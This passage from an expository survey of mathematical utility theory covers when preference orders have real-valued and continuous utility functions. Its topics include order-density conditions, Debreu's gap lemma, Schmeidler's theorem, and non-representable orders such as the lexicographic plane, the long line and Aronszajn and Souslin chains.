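Birkhoff's version agrees with Debreu's if the agent is never indifferent between different options. If x and y are both outside Z, then any z in Z with x ≽ z ≽ y is different from both of them, so it lies strictly between them. Conversely, if x or y is in Z, that option can be the z in Debreu's version.

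If an agent is indifferent between some options, we have to apply Birkhoff's version to the indifference classes. Suppose payments can be any real number, and an agent cares only whether a payment is at least 100 dollars. The function that is 1 for payments of at least 100 and 0 for the others represents these preferences. But every countable set of payments leaves out some payment above 100 and some payment below it, and no payment lies strictly between those two in the agent's ranking, so the condition fails for payments. It holds for indifference classes because there are only two, and Z can contain both. Debreu's version can be applied directly to options.

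The terms are easy to confuse. Hack and colleagues call a set "order dense" if it satisfies the strict version and "Debreu dense" if it satisfies the weak one. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, says that a countable "order dense" subset is necessary and sufficient for a utility function, which is correct only in Birkhoff's or Debreu's sense of the phrase. A reader who combined Varma's statement with the strict definition would wrongly conclude that the whole numbers have no utility function.

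### Separability and jumps

Density also has a topological meaning, which differs from the one used in the theorem. In the order topology, the basic open sets are the open intervals, which consist of all options strictly between two given options, all options better than a given one, or all options worse than a given one. A set is dense in this topology if it has a member in every non-empty open interval. An order with a countable dense set is called separable.

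A separable order need not have a utility function. Take again the points (a, b) with a real and b equal to 0 or 1, and let Z be the set of points (q, 0) with q rational. If some point lies strictly between (a, b) and (c, d), then a and c differ, so there is a rational q between them and (q, 0) lies strictly between the two points. Z also has members above and below every point. So Z is countable and dense in the order topology, and the order is separable. But (a, 1) and (a, 0) form a jump for every real a. The open interval between them is empty, so Z can be topologically dense without separating them. A utility function would have to separate the two points of every jump, and there are uncountably many jumps.

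Isidore Fleischer gave the missing condition in 1961. Mehta (1986) explains in *On a Theorem of Fleischer* that an order without indifference is order-isomorphic to a set of real numbers exactly when its order topology is separable and it has only countably many jumps.

This follows from the proofs above. Given a utility function, the set A in the necessity proof is countable and dense in the order topology, and by step 3 there are countably many jumps. For the converse, take a countable set that is dense in the order topology and add one end of each jump. If x ≻ y, then either some option lies strictly between them, and so does a member of the dense set, or x and y form a jump, and we have added one of its ends. The enlarged set is therefore countable and order-dense.

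Mehta gives a different proof that a utility function exists. He inserts a copy of an open interval of real numbers into each jump, so the enlarged order has no jumps. Because there are countably many jumps, the rational points of the inserted intervals form a countable set. Together with the original dense set, these points satisfy even the strict version of density. Mehta then uses a separation theorem of Nachbin to get a utility function for the enlarged order. Restricting that function to the original options gives a utility function for them.

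An order can fail either part of Fleischer's condition while satisfying the other. The lexicographic order on the whole plane has no jumps, since there is another point between any two, but it is not separable. For every real a, the points strictly between (a, 0) and (a, 1) form a non-empty open interval. These uncountably many intervals do not overlap, so no countable set has a member in each of them. When the second coordinate can only be 0 or 1, the order is separable but has uncountably many jumps, one from (a, 0) to (a, 1) for each real a.

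### Who proved the theorem

The theorem has several names because it developed in stages, partly outside economics. In 1895 Cantor proved that any countable order with no first or last member, and with another member between any two, can be matched one-to-one with the rational numbers in a way that preserves the order. The lecture notes *Linear Orders, Discrete, Dense, and Continuous* give the other cases, in which an otherwise similar order with a first member, a last member or both matches the rationals between 0 and 1 with the corresponding endpoints included.

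Cantor characterized the real line in a similar way. An order is a copy of the real line if it has no first or last member, every non-empty subset with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and some countable subset has a member strictly between any two points. The strict version of density works here because the real line has no jumps.

A utility function only requires the order to match some part of the real line, and that part can have jumps. The theorem for this case is often named after Birkhoff, because of the 1948 edition of his *Lattice Theory*. Mehta and Herden (1997) also credit Arthur Milgram in their title, *The continuous analogue and generalization of the classical Birkhoff-Milgram theorem*. Milgram's *Partially ordered sets, separating systems and inductiveness* (1939) appeared nine years before that edition. Mandler follows the custom in economics by crediting Birkhoff and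 Debreu.

Debreu's 1954 chapter brought the condition into the theory of preference, where agents can be indifferent between different options. Debreu also wanted the utility functions to be continuous. According to Mehta, Samuel Eilenberg had already proved in 1941 that an order on a separable and connected space (one that does not split into two separate open pieces) is a copy of a set of real numbers. Starting from Birkhoff's theorem, Fleischer later derived Debreu's results on continuous utility from his own condition on jumps.

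Varma describes a similar division in the proofs that were standard by 1989. They used Cantor's theorem about ordered sets to prove that a utility function exists, and Debreu's gap lemma, a theorem in real analysis that the next section covers, to prove its continuity.

### What the condition means for an agent

We can think of a countable order-dense set as a fixed list of benchmarks. Suppose the agent compares an option x with each benchmark and records whether x is better, equally good or worse. If x ≻ y, then some benchmark zₖ is at most as good as x and at least as good as y. The two options cannot both be exactly as good as zₖ, so their records differ there. Two options with the same record are therefore equally good.

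The records also determine which of two options is better. Whenever x ≻ y, every entry for x is at least as favorable as the corresponding entry for y, so it is enough to compare the first entry at which the records differ. For any two options that are not equally good, that entry comes after finitely many comparisons, though there may be no number of comparisons that is enough for every pair. The formula for u scores each entry 2 for "better", 1 for "equally good" and 0 for "worse", then adds the scores, giving each entry half the weight of the one before it.

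No countable list of benchmarks can separate every pair of points that a lexicographic agent ranks differently. If the benchmarks are the points with rational coordinates, (√2, 1) and (√2, 0) compare the same way with every benchmark. Each benchmark's first coordinate is either smaller than √2, so both points are better, or larger, so both are worse. Adding (√2, 1/2) to the list would separate these two points, but the list would still fail to separate (a, 1) from (a, 0) for uncountably many other values of a.

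Chipman used an ordered series of utility functions in place of a single one. According to *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), he argued that anyone who insists on real-valued utility must assume that the space of commodities has a countable order-dense subset, and that countability in itself has no intuitive economic appeal.

A comparison with transitivity shows why the objection has force. If an agent violates transitivity, we can show the agent three options on which it fails and ask them to reconsider. If an agent's preferences have no countable order-dense subset, we can't point to particular options that show the violation. Every countable list of options fails to separate some pair, but we can always extend the list to cover that pair. No finite set of observed choices can count against the condition either, since every preference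 order on finitely many options has a utility function. It is hard to see how reflecting on particular choices could lead someone to find the condition attractive or notice having violated it.

An economist can reply that nobody has to assume the condition directly. If the options are bundles of goods in real-valued quantities, the bundles with rational quantities form a countable set that comes arbitrarily close to every bundle. If preferences are also continuous, meaning that small enough changes in two bundles never reverse a strict preference between them, then whenever the agent strictly prefers one bundle to another, some rational bundle is ranked between them. We can at least try to judge by reflection whether preferences are continuous.

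This reply works only when the options have such a structure. In *The Foundations of Utility*, Chipman (1960) wanted a theory of rational choice that assumes nothing about the special character of the set of alternatives, so he could not take a countable set of nearby bundles for granted.

The 2024 paper on Chipman's approach represents every preference order by giving each option a sequence of 0s and 1s, with one place for every indifference class. The entry is 1 if the option is at least as good as the members of that class and 0 otherwise. Of two options, the better one has a 1 at the first place where their sequences differ. If countably many places are enough to tell every two unequal options apart, we can give those places the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and add up the weights of the places that contain a 1 to get a real-valued utility. If no countable set of places is enough,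 the order has no real-valued utility function, but the sequences still represent it.

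## Continuous preferences and continuous utility functions

If an agent's preferences over bundles of goods are continuous, the bundles with rational quantities form a countable order-dense set, so the agent has a utility function. Whether the same reasoning works for other options depends on what kind of space they form.

### Topological continuity

A preference order on the plane is continuous if, for every option x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do the options at most as good as x. A closed set in the plane contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. So if the order is continuous and every option in a convergent sequence is at least as good as x, the limit is too.

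The lexicographic order violates this condition. The points (5 + 1/n, 0), for n = 1, 2, 3, …, are all better than (5, 1) because their first coordinates are larger than 5, but they converge to (5, 0), which is worse than (5, 1). The other half of the condition also fails, because the points (5 − 1/n, 1) are all worse than (5, 0) but converge to (5, 1), which is better than (5, 0).

Options need not be points in the plane. A topology on a set specifies which of its subsets are open, and the closed sets are the complements of the open ones. In the plane, a set is open if it contains a disc around each of its points. Since a preference order is complete, the options that are not at least as good as x are exactly those worse than x. Continuity therefore also means that, for every x, the set of options worse than x and the set of options better than x are both open. If x ≻ y, then x is better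 than every option close enough to y.

An order with a continuous utility function u is continuous, because if u(xₙ) ≥ u(x) for every n and the options xₙ converge to z, then u(z) ≥ u(x). The harder question is whether continuous preferences always have a continuous utility function.

A direct way to construct a utility function for bundles of goods goes back to Herman Wold's work of 1943–44. Alcantud and Mehta, in *Constructive Utility Functions on Banach spaces*, describe the simplest case, in which an agent has continuous preferences and always prefers more of every good. The utility of a bundle is the distance from the origin to the equally good bundle on the diagonal, where the quantities of all goods are equal. Suppose an agent ranks bundles of two goods by the product of the quantities. Then (1, 4) is as good as (2, 2), so its utility is 2√2, and (1, 9) is as good as (3, 3), so its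 utility is 3√2.

Continuity guarantees that some diagonal bundle is exactly as good as (1, 4). The diagonal bundles at least as good as (1, 4) form a closed set, and so do those at most as good. Together these two sets cover the diagonal. They must share a bundle, because a half-line cannot be split into two disjoint closed pieces. For a lexicographic agent, however, (t, t) is worse than (1, 4) if t ≤ 1 and better if t > 1, so no diagonal bundle is exactly as good.

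### Two conditions that guarantee a utility function

The same reasoning works in spaces without a diagonal. A space is connected if it does not split into two separate open pieces. The real line and the plane are connected, but the set of numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 is not, because each of the two intervals is open within the set. A space is separable if some countable set has a member in every non-empty open set. The plane is separable because every disc contains a point with rational coordinates.

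**Theorem (Eilenberg, Debreu).** Every continuous preference order on a connected separable space has a continuous utility function.

Proof that a utility function exists. Let Z be a countable set with a member in every non-empty open set, and suppose x ≻ y. The options worse than x form an open set that contains y, and the options better than y form an open set that contains x. Every option is in at least one of these sets, because an option that is not worse than x is at least as good as x and hence better than y. Since the space is connected, the two sets overlap. The options strictly between x and y therefore form a non-empty open set, and Z has a member in it. So Z is order-dense, and the order has a utility function by the theorem of the previous section. ∎

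Eilenberg's version covers only agents who are never indifferent between different options, a restriction that Debreu removed. Economists were slow to notice Eilenberg's paper, according to *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2021). In his influential 1957 essays, Koopmans credited only Wold and Debreu.

Many sets of options are not connected, such as the set of bundles containing a whole number of cars and any amount of money. Debreu's second condition, second countability, covers such cases. A space is second countable if there is a list of open sets B₁, B₂, B₃, … such that every open set is a union of sets on the list. The plane is second countable, because we can list the open discs whose centers have rational coordinates and whose radii are rational. Every subset of a second countable space is second countable, so the set of bundles of cars and money is too,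 as a subset of the plane.

**Theorem (Debreu).** Every continuous preference order on a second countable space has a continuous utility function.

Proof that a utility function exists. Let u(x) be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n such that every member of Bₙ is worse than x. As with the weights for countable sets, equally good options get the same sum, and if x ≻ y, the sum for x includes every term in the sum for y. In that case the options worse than x also form an open set that contains y, so some Bₖ contains y and lies entirely within that set. The sum for x includes 2⁻ᵏ, but the sum for y does not, because y is in Bₖ and is not worse than itself. So u(x) > u(y). ∎

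This proof uses only half of continuity, that the options worse than x form an open set.

Each theorem covers spaces that the other does not. The whole numbers are second countable but not connected. For an example in the other direction, let an option be a consumption path, which assigns an amount to every moment between 0 and 1, and let each basic open set restrict the amounts at finitely many moments to given intervals. This space is connected. It is also separable, because there are countably many polynomials with rational coefficients and they can come arbitrarily close to any path at any finite set of moments. But it is not second countable. Given a countable list of open sets, choose inside each non-empty one a non-empty basic open set. Together these basic sets restrict only countably many moments, so some moment t is unrestricted. The open set of paths with an amount less than 1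 at t then contains no non-empty set on the list, so the list is not a base.

Without connectedness, separability does not guarantee that a continuous preference order has a utility function. *Continuity of Preference Relations for Separable Topologies* (Wakker 1988) shows that an order is continuous in some separable topology if and only if we can assign each option a pair (r, b), with r a real number and b equal to 0 or 1, so that the lexicographic order on the pairs matches the agent's ranking. The ranking compares r first and uses b only to break ties. A utility function exists if b is needed to break ties at only countably many values of r.

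Each theorem's extra condition guarantees this. If a value of r needs the tie-breaker, the order has a jump x ≻ y. The options better than y are exactly those at least as good as x, and the remaining options are exactly those worse than x. Both sets are open and together they cover the space, so a connected space has no jumps. A second countable space may have jumps, but for each jump x ≻ y, some set on the list contains y and nothing better than y. Different jumps need different sets, so there are only countably many jumps.

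### Utility without continuity, and continuity without utility

A discontinuous order can have a utility function. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and an agent likes 1/2 best and ranks the others by size. One utility function is u(1/2) = 2 and u(x) = x for all other x. The order is discontinuous because the numbers 1/2 − 1/n, for n ≥ 2, are all worse than 1, but their limit, 1/2, is better than 1.

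Whether an order is continuous depends on the topology. Every preference order is continuous in its own order topology, whose basic open sets are the order's open intervals. The order with 1/2 on top is continuous in its order topology, where 1/2 is not close to any other option. The lexicographic order is also continuous in its order topology, where (5 + 1/n, 0) does not converge to (5, 0) because every point in the sequence is better than (5, 1), which is better than (5, 0). Continuity rules out some orders only if we fix the topology independently of the agent's ranking, as we do when we measure distances between bundles by the quantities of goods.

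The order topologies of familiar examples also show that neither theorem works with fewer assumptions. The orders in the table are all continuous.

| Options and order | Connected | Separable | Second countable | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers, by size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, by size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real first coordinate, second 0 or 1, lexicographic | No | Yes | No | None |
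| Square with both coordinates from 0 to 1, lexicographic | Yes | No | No | None |
| The long line, by position | Yes | No | No | None |

The lexicographic square has no utility function for the same reason as the lexicographic plane. The long line has none for a different reason.

The long line is built from the countable ordinals, which start with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … and continue after all of them with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Each countable ordinal has only countably many others before it, but there are uncountably many countable ordinals. An ordinary half-line consists of the whole numbers with an interval of real numbers between each one and the next, and the long line consists of the countable ordinals with the gaps filled in the same way.

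Suppose an agent prefers options further along the long line. Up to any given point, the long line is a copy of an ordinary interval, so the order on that part has a utility function, but the whole order has none. Suppose u were a utility function for the whole order, and choose options x₁, x₂, x₃, … whose utilities approach the least upper bound of all utilities, or grow without limit if there is no bound. Each xₙ has only countably many ordinals before it, so only countably many ordinals come before at least one xₙ, and some countable ordinal y lies beyond them all. Then u(y) is greater than every u(xₙ), which is impossible if the utilities grow without limit. If they are bounded, u(y) is at least the least upper bound, and any option beyond y has a utility above it, which is also impossible.

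The problem with the long line also occurs in spaces that economists use. In a metric space, the topology comes from a distance between options. Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso (1993), in *On Non Representable Preferences*, prove that every metric space that is not separable has a continuous preference order with no utility function. One such space consists of the bounded infinite sequences of real numbers, which can represent consumption in each of infinitely many periods. The distance between two sequences is the least upper bound of the absolute differences between corresponding terms. The space is not separable because it contains uncountably many sequences of 0s and 1s, any two of which are at distance 1.

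The proof constructs a landscape whose heights are points on the long line. Because the space is not separable, it contains uncountably many options that are at least 3ε apart for some ε > 0. The proof assigns a different one of these options to each countable ordinal α and builds a hill of radius ε around it, rising continuously from height 0 at the edge to height α at the center. This is possible because the part of the long line from 0 to α is a copy of an ordinary interval. The hills do not overlap, and all other options have height 0. An agent who ranks options by height has continuous preferences. But any countable set of options has only countably many heights, and some hill is higher than all of them, so there is no utility function, by the same argument as for the long line. Estevez Toranzo and Hervés-Beloso (1995) later wrote about such preferences.

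Every separable metric space is second countable, so the theorems imply that all continuous preference orders on a metric space have utility functions if and only if the space is separable. The answer is more complicated for general topologies. *New characterizations of completely useful topologies in mathematical utility theory* (Bosi, Daris and Sbaiz, 2024) characterizes the topologies for which every upper semicontinuous preference order has an upper semicontinuous utility function. A preference order is upper semicontinuous if, for every option x, the options worse than x form an open set.

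A particular agent can have a utility function even if the space is not separable. An order is countably bounded if there is a countable set of options such that every option lies between two of them or is as good as one of them. Arias de Reyna and colleagues cite a 1987 theorem of Monteiro about path-connected spaces, in which a continuous path joins any two options. On such a space, a continuous preference order has a utility function if and only if it is countably bounded.

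Countable boundedness is enough because it gives a countable order-dense set. Choose a path between every two members of the bounding set, and suppose x ≻ y. Some path starts at an option at most as good as y and ends at an option at least as good as x. On this path, the points worse than x and the points better than y form two open sets that together cover the path. A path is connected, so the sets overlap. The overlap is open, so it contains the point that the path reaches at some rational time between 0 and 1. There are countably many paths and rational times, so the points reached at rational times form a countable order-dense set.

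If an agent has continuous preferences over infinite consumption sequences, with a best and a worst sequence, then the agent has a utility function even though the space is not separable. This result requires the space to be path-connected. The lexicographic square, which is connected but not path-connected in its order topology, has a best point, (1, 1), and a worst, (0, 0), but no utility function.

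### The gap lemma

So far we have proved only that utility functions exist. The formulas can give discontinuous functions even if the preferences are continuous. For example, if an agent ranks the real numbers by size and we use the rationals as the order-dense set, the formula from the previous section gives a function that is discontinuous at every rational.

For a simpler example, let the options be the numbers from 0 to 2, with larger numbers better, and let u(x) = x for x < 1 and u(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 1. The values of u fill [0, 1) and [2, 3]. The options 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on approach 1, and their utilities also approach 1, but u(1) = 2, so u is not continuous at 1. Subtracting 1 from the values in [2, 3] gives the continuous utility function v(x) = x.

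The set of values in this example has a gap, [1, 2), which includes its lower end but not its upper end. A continuous utility function can have a gap in its values too. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, the values of u(x) = x have the gap (1, 2), which includes neither end. This function is continuous because no options approach 2 from below or 1 from above.

**Gap lemma.** For every set S of real numbers, there is a strictly increasing function g on S such that every gap in the values of g is an open interval.

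If every gap in the values of u is open, then u is continuous in the order topology. To show this, we need to check that for every number r the options with u(x) > r form an open set. The proof for u(x) < r is the same.

- If r is the utility of some option x, these are the options better than x.
- If r is in a gap, the lower end of the gap is the utility of some option y, and these are the options better than y.
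- If r is between two values but is neither a value nor in a gap, there are values arbitrarily close above r. The set is then the union, over all z with u(z) > r, of the sets of options better than z.
- If r is below every value, the set contains every option, and if r is above every value, it is empty. The remaining case is that r is the least upper bound or greatest lower bound of the values without being a value, and the set is again empty or contains every option.

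Debreu stated the lemma in 1954 with an incomplete proof and published a full proof in 1964 in *Continuity Properties of Paretian Utility*. We can close a single half-open gap by sliding the values above it down, which makes the lemma look obvious, but this method can fail if there are infinitely many gaps.

The Cantor set is what remains of the numbers from 0 to 1 after we remove the open middle third, then the open middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. It consists of the numbers we can write in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 2. The removed intervals have total length 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1. If we also remove the lower end of every removed interval, every gap is half-open. The gaps below each remaining number x have total length x, so sliding each number down by the total length of the gaps below it would move them all to 0 and give every option the same utility.

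In this example, we can instead replace every digit 2 with 1 and read the result in base 2. The first removed interval had endpoints 1/3 and 2/3, which are 0.0222… and 0.2 in base 3. These become 0.0111… and 0.1 in base 2, which both equal 1/2, so the gap closes. The tie does not matter because we removed 1/3.

Several authors have since found shorter proofs of the lemma. *Debreu's Gap Theorem* (Beardon, 1992) gives one and cites another by Bowen from 1968. Varma's proof of continuity avoids the theorem from real analysis. *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (2010) uses the standard textbook construction of utility functions on countable ordered sets, which assigns numbers to the options one at a time.

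Assigning midpoints shows why this kind of construction works. If S is countable, we can list its members and assign each a number in turn. A member that lies between members already numbered gets the midpoint of its two nearest neighbors' numbers. A member above all those already numbered gets the highest number so far plus 1, and a member below them all gets the lowest minus 1.

Divide S into a lower part and an upper part. If the lower part has no greatest member, a new member infinitely often falls between the highest member numbered so far in the lower part and the lowest numbered so far in the upper part. Each time, the distance between the two parts' numbers halves, so it shrinks to 0 and there is no gap. The same happens if the upper part has no least member. A gap can therefore remain only if the lower part has a greatest member and the upper part has a least member. These two members'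 numbers are the ends of the gap, so the gap is open.

If S is uncountable, we apply this rule to a countable order-dense subset that includes both ends of every jump and the least and greatest members of S, if they exist. Every other member of S gets the least upper bound of the numbers assigned to members of the subset below it.

Together, the lemma and the argument about open gaps show that every preference order that has a utility function has one that is continuous in the order topology. *Continuous Paretian Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) attributes this result to Debreu's 1964 paper. If the order is continuous in some other topology, every set that is open in the order topology is also open in that topology, so the same function is continuous there too. This completes the proofs of both theorems.

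The order with 1/2 on top has a utility function that is continuous in its order topology. It has none that is continuous in the usual topology of the interval, because the order is not continuous in that topology.

Herden and Mehta (1996), in *Open gaps, metrization and utility*, show that the gap lemma and Debreu's theorem on continuous utility can each be proved from the other. Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, extends the lemma to agents who notice a difference only above a threshold. This case is harder because closing a gap must not change which values differ by more than the threshold.

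### Is continuity merely technical?

No finite set of choices can refute continuity alone. If an agent ranks finitely many bundles completely and transitively, some continuous function on all bundles reproduces that ranking. Many economists therefore regard continuity as a harmless mathematical convenience. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, quote Wakker's remark that topological assumptions "by themselves" are merely technical. Wakker added that we should judge assumptions in combination, and that continuity can have empirical meaning when combined with others.

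Khan and Uyanık give the example of an agent who chooses among the real numbers from 0 upwards and picks 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and 0 over 2. If the agent is never indifferent between different numbers, these preferences cannot be continuous. If the agent can also compare any two numbers, the first and third choices are enough to show this. Each number above 0 is then either better or worse than 0, and continuity would make the set of better numbers and the set of worse numbers both open. The numbers above 0 form a connected set, so one of these two sets would have to be empty, but 1 is better than 0 and 2 is worse.

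On the plane, every continuous preference order ranks some distinct points as equally good. Suppose x is neither a best nor a worst option. The plane remains connected if we remove x, so the options better than x and the options worse than x cannot cover the rest of it, and some other option must be as good as x. The lexicographic order ranks all points strictly, and so does the order from interleaved decimal digits on the unit square, so neither is continuous.

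Continuity can also imply completeness. David Schmeidler proved this in 1971 in an article barely longer than a page.

**Theorem (Schmeidler).** Let ≽ be a reflexive, transitive relation on a connected space, with x ≻ y for at least one pair. Suppose that for every option x, the sets {y : y ≽ x} and {y : x ≽ y} are closed, and the sets {y : y ≻ x} and {y : x ≻ y} are open. Then ≽ is complete.

For a complete relation, the conditions on open sets follow from the conditions on closed sets, but for an incomplete relation they are separate assumptions.

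Proof.

1. Suppose x ≻ y. The set of options that are better than y or worse than x is open. It is also the set of options that are at least as good as y or at most as good as x, because anything as good as y is worse than x and anything as good as x is better than y. So it is closed as well. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. Hence every option is better than y or worse than x.
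2. Suppose v and w are not comparable. By step 1, v is better than y or worse than x. Assume v ≻ y, since the other case is the same with the directions reversed. Applying step 1 to v ≻ y, we find that w is better than y or worse than v. It is not worse than v, so w ≻ y.
3. The set of options worse than both v and w is open, and it contains y but not v. It is also the set of options at most as good as both, because an option that was at most as good as both and exactly as good as v would make v and w comparable, and likewise for w. So the set is closed as well, which is impossible in a connected space. ∎

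An agent with incomplete preferences on a connected space must therefore violate one of the continuity conditions. Suppose an agent considers one bundle at least as good as another exactly when it contains at least as much of both goods. These preferences satisfy the closed conditions. But the agent prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0) and cannot compare (1, 1) with (1 + 1/n, 0) for any n. Since these bundles approach (1, 0), the options worse than (1, 1) do not form an open set. Suppose instead that an agent prefers one bundle to another exactly when it contains more of both goods, and otherwise cannot compare different bundles. These preferences satisfy the open conditions. But (2, 1 + 1/n) is better than (1, 1) for every n, while the limit, (2, 1), is not comparable with (1, 1), so the options at least as good as (1, 1) do not form a closed set.

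Gerasimou calls preferences of the first kind "fragile", because an arbitrarily small change can make two strictly ranked options incomparable. Khan and Uyanık quote his argument that such a change casts doubt on the original strict preference. In the example, however, the strict preference seems sound, because (1, 1) has more of the second good than (1, 0) and no less of the first. The small change leaves the other bundle with more of the first good, and an agent who has no view about how to trade off the goods then has reason to stop comparing the bundles. For such an agent, the theorem is at least as much a reason not to assume continuity as it is a reason to accept completeness.

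The theorem fails for disconnected spaces. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, an agent who ranks the numbers within each interval by size but never compares numbers from different intervals has incomplete preferences that satisfy all the continuity conditions. Khan and Uyanık prove a general converse, that a space is connected if every transitive relation on it that satisfies the continuity conditions and has at least one strict preference is complete. Their result allows relations in which an option is not at least as good as itself. If such relations were excluded, a space of two isolated options would be a counterexample, because a strict preference between the two would make the relation complete.

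Khan and Uyanık call an assumption "hidden" in a theorem if the theorem's other assumptions imply it. Debreu's theorem for connected separable spaces assumes completeness, transitivity and continuity. If the agent has at least one strict preference, completeness and full transitivity follow from continuity, transitive indifference, and the assumption that an option better (or worse) than x is also better (or worse) than anything as good as x. Theorists who want to allow incomplete preferences on a connected set, such as the set of all lotteries over some fixed outcomes, therefore have to weaken continuity as well. Khan and Uyanık point out that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok did this in 2004, when they represented incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and that the resulting preferences are fragile.

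How much continuity implies also depends on which version we assume. Uyanik and Khan distinguish several, including versions that restrict attention to straight lines or to mixtures of two options, as the Archimedean axiom for lotteries does. These can be strictly weaker than ordinary continuity. Suppose an agent ranks the points of the plane by f(x, y) = xy²/(x² + y⁴), with f(0, 0) = 0, a standard calculus example that Uyanik and Khan associate with Genocchi and Peano. This function is continuous along every straight line, so an observer who offered the agent only options on a single line would never find a discontinuity. But f has its maximum value, 1/2, at every point (t², t) with t ≠ 0, and these points converge to (0, 0), where f is 0, so the set of best options is not closed. Uyanik and Khan show that a quasi-concave function, meaning one for which the options with at least a given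 value always form a convex set, is continuous if it is continuous along every straight line.

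## Other orders without a utility function, and utilities that are not real numbers

The lexicographic order on the plane has no utility function, but an order can lack one without containing a copy of that order. The long line is an example.

The ways an order can fail to have a utility function are easier to compare if we leave out indifference. A chain is a preference order in which the agent is never indifferent between two different options. Any preference order becomes a chain if we treat each indifference class as one option, and the order has a utility function exactly when the chain does. Beardon, Candeal, Herden and colleagues (2002) prove in *The non-existence of a utility function and the structure of non-representable preference relations* that a chain has no utility function exactly when it belongs to at least one of four kinds, which they call long, planar, Aronszajn-like and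 Souslin.

### Planar chains and long chains

A planar chain contains a copy of some subset of the lexicographic plane that has no utility function. A subset of the plane has no utility function exactly when uncountably many vertical lines each contain two or more of its points. If there are uncountably many such lines, the proof for the whole plane also works for the subset. If there are only countably many, the formula for rational first coordinates ranks all the points correctly once we add the first coordinates of these lines to its list of rationals.

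A lexicographic order can therefore lack a utility function even if the tie-breaker very rarely matters. Suppose the first attribute is a number a from 0 to 1, and the second can vary between 0 and 1 if a is in the Cantor set but is otherwise always 0. The Cantor set has total length 0, so the tie-breaker almost never matters for a value of a picked at random. But it is uncountable, so the lexicographic order on these pairs has no utility function. *Semicontinuous planar total preorders on non-separable metric spaces* (Campión, Candeal and Induráin, 2009) uses sets of this shape, with vertical segments on uncountably many points of a horizontal line.

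A long chain contains a copy of the countable ordinals, either in their usual order or reversed. The simplest example is an agent who prefers later countable ordinals to earlier ones. This agent has no utility function, by the same argument as for the long line.

The countable ordinals contain no planar chain. Campión and colleagues prove that every subset P of the lexicographic plane has a countable subset C such that each member of P is at most as good as some member of C. To find C, we choose countably many first coordinates that reach as far to the right as P does, and then countably many points of P on each of those vertical lines that reach as high as P does there. An uncountable set of countable ordinals has no such countable subset, because any countably many countable ordinals have a countable ordinal above them all, and the uncountable set has members beyond that one. So no uncountable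 set of countable ordinals is a copy of a subset of the plane. A countable set is not a planar chain either, because it has a utility function.

A continuous preference order on a path-connected metric space, such as the space of bounded consumption sequences, can lack a utility function only if it contains a long chain. By Monteiro's theorem, such an order lacks a utility function only if it is not countably bounded. This means that either every countable set of options has some option better than all of them, or every countable set has some option worse than all of them. In the first case, we can pick an option for each countable ordinal in turn, each better than all the earlier picks, because there are only countably many earlier picks. These picks form a copy of the countable ordinals. In the second case, the same method gives a reversed copy.

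Planar chains become possible if we weaken continuity to semicontinuity. Campión and colleagues show that every connected, non-separable metric space has a semicontinuous preference order that becomes a planar chain when we merge equally good options.

### Aronszajn chains

An Aronszajn chain is an uncountable chain that is not long and in which every subset with a utility function is countable. It contains no planar chain. If it did, we could take one point from each of the uncountably many vertical lines that the planar chain meets, and the first coordinate would be a utility function for the resulting uncountable set.

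The usual examples consist of sequences ordered lexicographically. For a countable ordinal α, a sequence of length α has one entry for each ordinal below α. We use sequences of whole numbers in which no number appears twice. For each countable ordinal α, we can choose such a sequence e(α) of length α so that, whenever α < β, e(α) differs from the first α entries of e(β) in only finitely many places. The options are all the sequences without repetitions that differ from the e(α) of the same length in only finitely many entries. The agent compares two options at the first entry where they differ and prefers the one with the larger number. If one option continues the other, the agent prefers the longer one.

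There are only countably many options of each length, because there are only countably many ways to change finitely many entries. Cutting an option short always gives another option.

No uncountable set X of these options has a utility function. If one did, X would have a countable order-dense subset Z, and some countable ordinal γ would be greater than the length of every member of Z. Only countably many options have length γ or less, so X has uncountably many longer members, and two of them, x ≻ y, must have the same first γ entries. Each z in Z is shorter than γ, so either x and y both continue z, or z first differs from both at the same entry. In both cases z is worse than both or better than both, so no member of Z lies between x and y, contradicting the order-density of Z.

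The chain is not long either. Suppose it contained a copy of the countable ordinals. For each countable ordinal γ, take the options in the copy with at least γ entries and cut each down to its first γ entries. These beginnings never get worse as we go up the copy, and they can take only countably many values, so from some point on they are all the same. The shared beginnings for different γ fit together into one sequence with a different whole number for every countable ordinal, which is impossible because there are only countably many whole numbers. The argument for a reversed copy is the same.

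### Counting intervals and Souslin's problem

The proof for the lexicographic plane works by counting intervals that do not overlap. The same method shows that the set of countable ordinals has no utility function, since each ordinal forms a jump with the next one and there are uncountably many jumps. By Fleischer's condition, a utility function exists exactly when the order is separable and has only countably many jumps. An order with uncountably many jumps, or uncountably many non-overlapping non-empty open intervals, therefore has no utility function.

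The harder question is whether an order that passes both counts must have a utility function. Such an order has only countably many jumps, so it has a utility function if it is separable. A Souslin chain is a chain that is not separable even though it has no uncountable family of non-overlapping non-empty open intervals. The usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that Souslin chains exist (Giarlotta 2005, *The representability number of a chain*), so we cannot give an example of one without assuming a further axiom.

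Cantor's characterization of the real line requires a countable subset with a member strictly between any two points. In a problem published in 1920, Mikhail Souslin asked whether the characterization still holds with that condition replaced by two others, that there is a point between any two points and that every family of non-overlapping open intervals is countable.

The Souslin Hypothesis states that there are no Souslin chains. If we assume it, a chain has a utility function if and only if it has countably many jumps and no uncountable family of non-overlapping non-empty open intervals. Vohra (1995), in *The Souslin Hypothesis and Continuous Utility Functions*, uses the hypothesis to give a simple characterization of preferences with continuous utility functions. Bosi and Zuanon use it to simplify their conditions on the topologies for which every continuous preference order has a continuous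 utility function.

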